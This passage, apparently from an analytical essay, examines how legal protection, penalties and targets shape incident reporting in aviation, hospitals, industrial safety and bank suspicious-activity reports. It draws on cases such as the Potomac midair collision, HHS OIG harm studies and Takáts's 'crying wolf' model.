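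The court imposed no penalty, so if the trial caused the fall, either the trial itself or the fear of another one must have discouraged reporting. That fear had some basis. Hudson notes that a clause in Dutch aviation law on endangering air traffic was broad enough to cover almost any incident worth reporting.

The 50% figure comes from organisations that were campaigning for legal protection, and Moxon doesn't give the underlying counts or the period they cover. The Dutch and Danish falls in reporting were both about half, but the apparent cause was a prosecution in the Dutch case and disclosure in the Danish one.

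*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code, and safety reporting* (Houtman, 2009) offers some supporting evidence from 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining the country's air traffic service. He found that pilots and controllers were often willing to talk to the police without legal advice, so openly that they incriminated themselves. He argues that people stop talking openly once they fear prosecution. His interviews make this plausible, but they can't establish how many reports the Schiphol case deterred.

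### Does immunity protect bad conduct?

One objection to these schemes is that careless people can escape punishment by filling in a form. The exclusions deny protection in the worst cases, and NASA's five-year condition stops a pilot from relying on the waiver after every violation. According to SKYbrary's article, gross negligence and substance abuse are extremely rare in aviation incidents, but that claim comes from a Naviair investigator, and investigators are less likely to hear about people who have something serious to hide.

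How much authorities lose by granting immunity depends on what they would have known without it. Suppose a mechanic reports an error that nobody else would have found. A prosecutor who can't use the report loses very little, because the mechanic probably wouldn't have reported the error without the promise of protection. The FAA gives up more under NASA's waiver, which only matters when the FAA has found the violation some other way and could have imposed a penalty.

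The waiver may also affect which incidents NASA hears about. Pilots gain most from filing when a controller or radar has probably already detected their mistake. They are unlikely to be penalized for an error nobody else noticed, so the waiver gives them less reason to report it, although many people report for other reasons.

Hudson accepts that some people will go free who perhaps should not, but thinks society may lose more when people don't report. He also argues that the threat of prosecution does not make aviation professionals more careful. He cites no test of this claim, and it would be difficult to run one.

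Hudson is more persuasive when he suggests that lawmakers reconsider the exclusion for accidents, which both NASA's system and the Danish law contain. Under this exclusion, a controller whose mistake causes a collision may face trial, while one who makes the same mistake has legal protection if the aircraft miss each other by chance. But families of people who die in an accident have a strong claim to an open inquiry, and few parliaments would accept immunity after a crash.

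Danish reports are exempt from the freedom of information act, which protects the people who file them but also stops journalists from using the reports to check whether the regulator ignored a danger. The regulator publishes anonymous annual summaries instead, and the public has to trust its choice of what to include.

### Why more reports need not mean more safety

None of these cases shows that flying became safer when people reported more, or more dangerous when they reported less. Denmark's record of private pilots entering runways by mistake shows how hard it is to tell. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. It recorded 23 such events that year, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

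The jump in 2003 probably reflects greater awareness after the campaign, though 2003 could also have been a bad year. Christensen regards the later decline as an improvement, and he may be right, because Danish aviation as a whole kept reporting. But private pilots could have lost interest in reporting after the campaign ended. A count from ground radar or cameras would help decide between these explanations.

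Data from NATS, the British air traffic service, allow a slightly better comparison. Werfelman and Paylor (2007), in *Keys to Safety*, report that staff filed just over 1,600 reports in 2005 and 1,700 in 2006, while the number of serious incidents was largely unchanged. Serious incidents are harder to overlook, so their stability suggests that staff were reporting more of the minor ones. The figures give no sign that the extra reports made flying safer, at least within a year.

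Safety can also appear to improve while reporting does not. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol said that an independent study had found air traffic safety improving in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed this on the lack of just culture protection in most European states. At least part of its evidence of improvement was that states complied better with its safety requirements, which does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

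A recent American example is just as ambiguous. ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines and business aviation, runs a protected reporting scheme. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and recorded violations falling from six to none. The foundation suggests better safety and the end of winter as possible reasons, but it also says that people may have been participating less. NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, so there was no general collapse in reporting.

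### What flight recorders and radar add

Flight recorders and the FAA's position data, which comes from radar and other surveillance, can show how many times a month two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other, but they rarely show why. A pilot may report a blocked radio call or a confusing chart, neither of which appears on a radar track.

Automatic systems also have built-in blind spots. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns the crew about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. It does not give those instructions below about 900 feet. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier for American Airlines, required its pilots to report the instructions but not the warnings, so they did not have to report a close call below that height. About half the airliners using Washington's Reagan National airport were also not set up to save the warnings in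 their flight data.

### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA airliner landing at Reagan National collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between airliners and helicopters there for years, and surveillance systems had recorded many more.

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB, compares the sources:

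| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by people | Close calls between airliners and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to climb or descend | 15 a month |
| FAA risk software | Passes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| FAA position data | Passes within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
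| FAA position data | Passes within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

A rate of 5.6 a month is about 67 a year, so people filed roughly one report for every four passes within 500 feet and one for every 44 within 1,000 feet. These ratios are only a rough guide to the capture rate. Some reports may describe events that met neither threshold, and many of the passes may have broken no rule, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight.

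The best-known count is much larger. FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that the NTSB had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024, or 390 a month, which matches the rate from the FAA's risk software. The total therefore seems to include every pass within about a nautical mile, although the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system. Gizmodo puts the number of serious events at 85, or about two a month. Price notes that early and later estimates conflicted and that "close encounter" had no standard definition.

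Whichever count is used, somebody had evidence of the danger. The reports also described problems that contributed to the collision, including helicopters flying above their altitude limits and controllers doing two jobs at once. In the position data, 49% of helicopters on Route 4, the route involved in the collision, had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

Each organisation that might have acted had only part of this information. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, found that the Army's reporting systems contained no reports of near misses around the airport. The Army also did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defence policy required a programme to do this, but an Army official said nobody had funded it. PSA and the pilots' and controllers' unions said they had not identified a heightened risk of collision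 with helicopters. Data pooled from airlines in a national programme had shown some risk near two bridges, but the programme's collision-avoidance data did not cover altitudes low enough to show the danger closer to the runway.

Before the midair collision over the Potomac River, the FAA had the position data but was not using some of its systems to track close encounters. In 2022 it began a new kind of review to find patterns in such events, then stopped after three months to revise the method. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns, and a working group on helicopters had proposed changes to Route 4 that the FAA did not adopt. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse the available data sufficiently or take corrective action in time.

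Protected reporting could not fix this, because learning broke down after people had reported. Formal protection had not removed fear either. An FAA scheme had let controllers report without punishment for more than a decade, yet Price lists fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the problems in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

The collision gives Dekker some support, because the NTSB found that relying on pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight had gradually become normal. But several controllers saw the danger and said so, which is evidence against the idea that nobody inside an organisation can recognise drift before an accident.

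Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An analyst who saw 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet would have needed figures from other busy airports to know whether that was unusual. But anyone reviewing Route 4 could have worked out from a chart and the approach angle how little separation it allowed. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have had only about 75 feet between it and an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the airport.

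The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but Homendy said the NTSB could find no evidence that it had. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision. Price analysed position data going back to January 2018.

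## Whether targets and penalties reduce harm or only its record: hospitals and industry

Around Reagan National airport, surveillance systems counted close calls whether or not anybody reported them. The nearest equivalent in hospitals is record review. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this nationally for two groups of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event it found, which gives an unusually direct estimate of the share of events those systems capture. Medicare also withholds money from hospitals over some of the infections their patients catch.

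### How much harm hospitals record

For the later study, reviewers examined the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 harm events, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death. Events counted whether or not they involved a mistake, and the reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of them. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. In July 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* concluded that the hospitals' systems had missed about half.

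Hospitals had not captured 49% of the patient harm events. They had definitely captured 94 events, or 35%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, investigators could not tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

An earlier study used the same basic method on patients discharged ten years before. Its results appear in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

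| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Month of discharge | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Where a record counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting systems or other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | | 16% |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
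| Captured events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memo that accompanied the later report, writes that the fall from 86% to 49% suggests a large improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from the later study accepting more kinds of record rather than from staff reporting more. The 2012 study had already counted specialised systems, such as those for tracking infections, but the 2025 study added other forms of surveillance. Hospitals had most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

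If hospitals had missed all of the unclear cases, the share of missed events would have fallen only to 65%. The inspectors seem unsure how to describe the trend. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025), an overview of its work, calls the new results similar to those of more than a decade ago but allows that hospitals may have become better at capturing harm.

Record review and monitoring don't depend on staff to report harm but, as with flight recorders, the hospital may learn less from them about what went wrong. The administrators HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 report knew that staff reports were incomplete, but valued them because people who were present could describe the patient and the circumstances.

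Hospitals also seem to have investigated a smaller share of the events they recorded, though the two groups of events are not strictly comparable. When they decided not to investigate, they said that the harm was not preventable, that it was a known risk of the treatment, or that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it.

### Why staff leave harm out

In 46% of the missed events, staff saw what had happened as a known complication or side effect rather than as harm. This was the most common reason for a missing record, and it had nothing to do with punishment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, hospitals had trouble telling another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, 16% did not meet the hospitals' reporting criteria, and 4% appeared after the patient had gone home. Hospitals said that only 8% were events their systems should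 have captured.

Most of these events were therefore lost before anyone decided whether to report them. If a surgical nurse expects a few wound infections every month, promising not to punish her will not make her report one, because she doesn't think there is anything to report. Dekker made the same objection to just culture, and it applies better here than in Danish aviation, where the authorities told controllers what to report.

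The 2012 report shows how much this depends on what hospitals teach staff to notice. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, a common cause of harm. Hospital safety campaigns often focus on falls. Severity made little difference to reporting, and staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Administrators explained that staff tended to associate incident reports with errors, so harm without a visible error often went unrecorded.

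Reporting rules can be one reason hospitals miss harm. Several hospitals in the later study required staff to disclose only harm that led to serious injury or death. In the earlier study, 9% of all events went unreported because they were not on the hospital's mandatory list. Staff can take such a list to mean that they may ignore everything else.

These explanations do not rule out fear, because they came from hospitals answering a federal inspector, and in the later study they were given in 2023 about events from 2018. A manager may not know that a nurse kept quiet out of fear, or may not want to say so. Fear could explain more in the 2012 report, where 25% of all events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed a colleague would report them. Even if fear explained all of those cases, it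 would account for less than a third of the unreported events, provided the administrators classified the rest correctly.

Another HHS OIG study found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls in which a Medicare resident suffered a major injury and went to hospital. Confusion about definitions is a weaker explanation here, because staff are unlikely to mistake such a fall for a normal part of care.

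HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented. It also recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize a rule that holds hospitals accountable for harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025 although no action had been taken. Given the reasons hospitals gave for missing harm events, common definitions would probably help them record more of them than stricter accountability would.

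### Reports that never leave the hospital

Hospitals did not always report events when they were required to. Of the 94 captured events, hospitals had to report 15 to the federal government, their state or both, but they reported only five. According to Maxwell, they reported four of the nine events covered by federal rules and one of the eight covered by state rules, with two events covered by both. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths. With only 15 such events in the sample, the national reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 62%.

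Hospitals again pointed to confusion. Some wrongly believed that an event did not meet the criteria, and others could not tell whether they had reported it. In one case, staff did not report an intestinal infection called *C. diff* because they thought the patient had arrived with it. Physicians working for HHS OIG found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

That may have been an honest mistake. But whether Medicare pays for treating an infection can depend on the same judgement about when the infection began.

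### Refusing to pay for infections

Medicare used to pay hospitals to treat infections the hospitals had caused. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Bastani, Goh and Bayati) cites an estimate that an infection could increase a hospital's margin on an intensive care patient more than eightfold, because the patient stayed longer and needed more services. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying extra for certain complications it considered preventable.

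To apply this policy, Medicare relies on hospitals to mark each diagnosis on a claim as present or absent on admission. An infection usually counts as present if the hospital detects it within about 48 hours. If it appears later, the hospital is responsible and receives nothing extra for treating it.

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, tested whether nonpayment reduced infections. They followed 398 hospitals or health systems from January 2006 to March 2011 and looked for a change in trend after the policy began. The policy targeted two of the infections they studied, bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters. The third, pneumonia in patients on ventilators, was not targeted, so it served as a comparison.

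| Infection | Target of the policy? | Rate after the policy relative to the rate before, adjusted for earlier trends | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream, from central catheters | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Urinary, from bladder catheters | Yes | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, in patients on ventilators | No | 0.99 | 0.52 |

A ratio of 1.00 means no change. Rates of all three infections had been falling long before October 2008, and the policy made no measurable difference to any of them. A simple before-and-after comparison would probably have made the earlier decline look like an effect of Medicare's policy.

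The result also counts against the idea that the penalty led hospitals to leave infections out of the record. Lee and colleagues used reports to the National Healthcare Safety Network, an infection-tracking system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rather than bills. If the policy had led hospitals to hide infections from that system, the recorded rates should have dropped, and they did not. But payment depended on the bills, so a hospital that wanted to avoid the penalty only had to change how it described an infection there.

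### Changing the label instead of the infection

Bastani and her colleagues looked for signs of this in Medicare claims. A hospital could avoid the penalty by leaving an infection off the claim or marking it as present on admission. The researchers call both practices upcoding, whether or not the hospital intended them.

A suspicious claim is hard to recognise, because a hospital that reports few hospital-acquired infections may simply be good at preventing them. The researchers therefore compared states. Some states required hospitals to give details of each infection and analyse its causes, and could audit them and fine them for deliberate misreporting. Hospitals there should have caused fewer infections and been better at spotting those that patients brought with them. If claims were honest everywhere, these hospitals would have reported fewer hospital-acquired infections and more infections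 present on admission than hospitals in other states. The claims contradicted this, which suggests that hospitals in the less strict states were marking hospital-acquired infections as present on admission or leaving them out.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that over 10,000 of the nearly 60,000 claims a year for infections present on admission were actually for infections caught in hospital. Medicare paid about $200 million a year for those 10,000 claims. The estimate is reliable only if the researchers accounted for differences between patients, since patients in some states may arrive with more infections.

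Checking claims against medical records has not settled the question. One review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found many errors of this kind, while a review of a few hundred records from across the country found very few. Both samples were small for such rare events.

The study also can't show that hospitals mislabelled more infections because of the penalty. Hospitals began marking infections as present on admission only in 2008, shortly before the policy took effect, so the researchers had no earlier period for comparison. Some of the errors could come from poor communication between nurses and the staff who turn their notes into billing codes, which would happen even without a penalty. Whatever the cause, Medicare was paying for infections it meant to exclude and receiving inaccurate data on where they began.

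The stricter states, by contrast, penalised hospitals for giving false information, much as OSHA fined employers for leaving injuries out of their logs. They did not tie money to the number of infections, and their hospitals' claims appeared to be more accurate. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), the researchers therefore preferred compulsory reporting and targeted audits to higher penalties.

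### A larger penalty

Since October 2014, Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has cut Medicare payments by 1% for the worst-performing quarter of hospitals. Because the penalty depends on rank, some hospitals will lose money even if every hospital improves.

*Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* explains that each hospital gets one score based on its billing data and five based on infections recorded in the National Healthcare Safety Network. Lee and colleagues used this network to track infections when payment depended on bills, but its records now count toward the penalty. A hospital can therefore improve its score by preventing infections or by recording fewer of them. It can also lose money for failing to report, but only if somebody notices the missing report.

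The larger penalty has no clear benefit so far. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, compared infections after two targeted operations, abdominal hysterectomy and colon surgery, with those after untargeted operations. He found no significant effect, but his data ended in September 2015, less than a year after the penalties started, and he urges caution.

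*Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* examined whether the programme and a related one had affected safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, differently from others. It found no significant difference, but the uncertainty was large. For infections after colon surgery, the relative change in odds could have been anything from about a half to more than seven. The comparison also doesn't show whether both groups improved equally or neither improved.

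Bastani and colleagues worry that a higher penalty will put more pressure on hospitals to mislabel infections and will punish those that record them accurately. They suggest that hospitals with higher reported rates may be the better ones. In Morantz's study, union mines had fewer deaths but more recorded injuries, which shows that safer workplaces can record more harm. But a high infection rate can also result from dirty catheters, and a patient choosing a hospital can't tell whether that or honest recording is the cause.

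Medicare's results look worse than those of California's workplace inspections, which probably did reduce injuries. This may be because an inspector visits the workplace and can point to an unguarded machine, whereas Medicare sees only what the hospital sends it, and its penalties give the hospital a reason to improve but no guidance on how to do so.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

A criminal charge is a far more personal threat than a 1% payment cut. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught told the hospital about her mistake, but it did not report the error to the state as it should have. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

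The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict could discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. Eurocontrol's claim that reports fell after the Schiphol prosecution makes this prediction plausible. A fall in incident reports after March 2022 would not be enough to confirm it, because hospitals were also coping with the pandemic and staff shortages. A survey in which nurses said they felt less willing to report would not be enough either, since they might still report when it mattered. A fair test would compare incident reports with the harm found by reviewing patient records, before and after the verdict, in Tennessee and in other states.

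Fear of prosecution would affect whether staff report obvious errors, such as taking the wrong drug from a cabinet. These errors make up a small share of harm, but they are the events that the person involved can tell the hospital most about. Fear would not affect the reporting of most of the harm that HHS OIG found missing, because staff had not recognised it as harm.

### Bonuses and zero targets

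Employers in other industries often reward low injury numbers instead of punishing high ones. Suppose a building site with 50 workers expects two injuries a year and pays everyone $500 after a year without one. A worker who reports a sprained wrist can cost the whole crew $25,000, so colleagues may pressure each other not to report injuries.

The bonus also rewards hiding injuries as much as preventing them. If injuries happen independently of one another, the site has about a 14% chance of going a year without any and collecting the bonus, even if it changes nothing. Halving the true number of injuries raises the chance of collecting it to 37%. Hiding half of them has the same effect and costs much less than buying scaffolding.

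It is less certain that workers respond this way than that the arithmetic is right, because the US Government Accountability Office found little research on the question in its 2012 review. A company can avoid much of the problem by rewarding something else, such as pointing out hazards or attending training. Workers paid for reporting hazards may report trivial ones, but the payment gives them no reason to conceal an injury.

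There is some evidence from construction that the way managers treat safety affects what gets recorded. *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared contractors' official injury logs with a separate count of injuries that should have been in them. Contractors whose employees thought safety mattered little to the company, known as a poor safety climate, left out a larger share. This suggests that the firms most in need of attention can look safer than they are. The comparison can't show that a poor climate caused the omissions, because a firm that cares little about safety may also be careless with its paperwork.

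A target of zero accidents is the strictest version of this incentive, since a single injury means failure. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?*, compared large British contractors that had such policies with others that did not. Serious accidents appeared to be slightly more common under the zero policies. Deaths and serious injuries are hard to hide, so differences in reporting alone are unlikely to explain the result. But they are also rare, so the difference could be due to chance, and a contractor may adopt a zero target because its projects are dangerous or because someone has recently died. The study is a reason to doubt that zero targets prevent serious accidents, but it doesn't establish that the targets cause them.

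### Good injury figures before two disasters

A company can record every injury honestly and still know little about its risk of an explosion. Leveson distinguishes workplace safety from system safety, which engineers in heavy industry usually call personal safety and process safety. Gloves and handrails improve personal safety, while process safety depends on things like working pressure gauges, sound pipes and the correct response to an alarm.

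On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit, and faulty instruments had given them false readings of the level. Liquid had also risen too high during earlier start-ups, but the refinery had not treated those as near misses. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

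Five years later, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 people. Dekker and Pitzer note that the blowout followed six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. Misreading a test injures no one unless the well then blows out, so an injury count would not record the mistake.

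According to Dekker and Pitzer, BP said in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage effectively. This supports their claim that paperwork can get in the way of managing risk, though a company with many processes can still lack one it needs.

Texas City and Macondo are often cited as proof that injury targets drive problems underground. That may have happened too, but it isn't needed to explain why the figures gave no warning. A hidden count and a count of the wrong thing call for different remedies:

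| | Hidden count | Count of the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A worker conceals a sprained wrist to protect the team's bonus | A refinery judges its risk of explosion by its number of sprained wrists |
| What an independent count of injuries would show | More injuries than the company recorded | The same number |
| Useful remedy | Remove the reason to hide injuries, and audit the record | Measure leaks, faulty alarms, overdue inspections and abnormal start-ups |

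Protecting people who report would therefore have helped BP only if they reported the right things. A worker who felt safe reporting a cut hand would still have told the company nothing about the liquid level in the tower.

Hospital administrators told HHS OIG in the 2012 study that under-reporting could draw money towards preventing sudden, visible harm, such as falls. Blood clots develop over days and are harder to detect, so they may get less attention than they deserve. A hospital with a complete and honest record of its falls could still misdirect its money if its record of clots is incomplete.

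Pressure can distort better measures of process safety too. A refinery that ties managers' bonuses to the number of overdue inspections gives them a reason to inspect on time, but also to rush inspections or extend the deadlines. When Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed, the check on its jackscrew was not overdue, because the airline had extended the deadline.

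## Whether more reporting duties bring more information: banks and company accounts

Hospitals and building sites tend to record too few of their failures. American banks may report too much, because they face large fines for failing to report a money launderer and none for reporting an innocent customer. They now file millions of reports a year, and investigators can't read them all. Companies have an incentive not to report weaknesses in their own accounts, because an honest report can count against them later.

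### How banks report their customers

US banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. Criminals know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it. So since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgement. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings*, a bank must generally file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve certain kinds of suspicious activity.

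The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn a simple rule and work around it. This also means a bank can never be sure a transaction is innocent. One report wrongly named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, as a possible money launderer.

### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that higher fines for missed reports can leave the authorities knowing less. In the model in his 2006 draft, a bank can pay to check each transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government investigates some transfers and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report.

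Two features of the model cause the trouble. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only that the bank filed one. And the bank pays nothing for a false alarm except the cost of filing. Once it has checked a transfer, it will therefore report it whenever

chance of laundering × chance that the government finds it × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time. The checks mark 10,800 transfers as suspicious, and 900 of those, or 1 in 12, are laundering. Of the 89,200 transfers that look ordinary, 100 are laundering, or 1 in 892. Suppose also that a check costs $5, a report costs $50 and the government finds 1% of unreported laundering.

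| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $116,000 | Checks nothing and reports nothing | 0 | |
| $116,000 to $4.46 million | Reports transfers that look suspicious | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above $4.46 million | Reports everything | 100,000 | 1% |

With a fine of $5 million, leaving even an ordinary-looking transfer unreported costs the bank about $56 on average, so the bank spends $50 to report it instead. The bank therefore reports every transfer, and a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise at first, then fall back to where they would have been with no fine. Takáts calls this pattern an information Laffer curve, after the economists' curve in which tax revenue rises and then falls as tax rates increase. At a fine this high,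 society is worse off than with no fine, because the bank has paid for checks and reports that provide no information.

In the model, if the government investigates more and finds 2% of unreported laundering instead of 1%, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything halves to $2.23 million. Takáts argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, since the government will be investigating more anyway. He thinks the Patriot Act, which tightened the rules after the attacks of September 2001, may have set fines too high.

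He proposes lowering the fines, temporarily exempting banks with a good reporting record from them, or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. Each bank would then still have a reason not to file useless reports, but the industry would not pay more overall.

### Eight cases or nine

Real banks don't report every transfer, but reports can lose much of their value well before that point. Suppose a bank files 100 reports, eight of them about real launderers, and investigators read them all and find the eight cases. After the fine goes up, the bank files 2,000 reports, nine of them about real launderers, but investigators still have time to read only 100. If they choose at random, they will find 0.45 cases on average (100 × 9/2,000), or about one every two years if these are annual figures.

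The record now holds nine real cases instead of eight, so the capture rate has gone up, but investigators learn far less from the record. Similarly, nurses on a ward where alarms sound all day can miss the one that matters.

Investigators would not have to choose reports at random if software ranked them. A perfect ranking would put all nine cases in the first 100 reports, and investigators would find one more case than they did before the fine went up. To match the earlier result, the software would have to put eight of the nine in the first 100. If it put only half of them there, investigators would find 4.5 cases, ten times as many as by chance but little more than half of what they found before the increase.

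The software would do the ranking that the bank used to do when it chose which 100 transfers to report, but the bank knows things about its customers that a report may leave out. Better software could still outperform the bank, especially by linking reports from different banks about the same person. Takáts's model can't show this benefit because it has only one bank and one transfer, and its reports contain no details to rank them by.

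### The evidence for crying wolf

Takáts compared fines, reports and prosecutions in the United States. Fines and restitution for money laundering, including those paid by individuals, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for missed reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

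FinCEN saw something similar in 2005, when it warned that banks were becoming convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. It called this defensive filing.

These trends fit the model, but they are weak evidence that fines caused the decline in prosecutions. The decline began before the Patriot Act and before FinCEN fined anyone for failing to file reports. Prosecutors' priorities also changed after September 2001. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so his figures would exclude a case in which a report helped convict someone of drug trafficking.

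A study of Italian banks was more reassuring. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took some follow-up action. The increase extended beyond low-quality reports, which would not have happened if the banks were only protecting themselves.

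This doesn't refute Takáts, because his model predicts that moderate pressure will improve reporting. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspectors came. Inspectors can also explain what a useful report looks like, which a bank can't learn from a fine. But the study is evidence that an increase in reports after enforcement isn't always noise.

### How much the authorities use the reports

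American banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, but also calls it a record.

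Unnamed sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most of these reports. Investigators mostly search them for people they already suspect, so unread reports are less of a problem than they would be if investigators worked through them in order, as in the example above. A report that nobody read when it arrived can still turn up years later in a search for the customer's name. Government users searched FinCEN's data about 64 million times in fiscal 2025.

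The clearest picture of how bank reports are used comes from the tax authority's criminal investigators. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one bank report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. The reports seem to help with existing investigations far more often than they start new ones. The 88.6% is also hard to interpret, because two-thirds of the suspects had a currency transaction report, and anyone who runs a busy restaurant might have one too. The figure would be more informative if we knew how many similar people who were never investigated also had reports.

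FinCEN also reports that 91% of the users who answered its survey found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But it cautions that too few users replied, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found FinCEN's usefulness surveys unreliable.

GAO has better data on currency transaction reports. According to its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal. Yet nearly all the agencies with direct access used the reports and considered them important. These findings are compatible because investigators can't know in advance which reports they will need. But the unused reports take banks time to file and expose the finances of people who have done nothing wrong.

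Much of the growth in these reports happened without anyone deciding that the authorities needed more of them. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never raised it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 by 2023, and GAO calculated that adjusting it would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. As with Alaska Airlines' greasing interval, the duty changed a great deal even though the people responsible for it didn't change the original decision.

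GAO's interviews also support Takáts's account of banks' incentives. Banks may exempt some customers, such as large listed companies, from currency transaction reports, but representatives of large and regional banks said they rarely did so. Claiming an exemption took more time, cost more and carried a greater risk of breaking the rules than filing the report.

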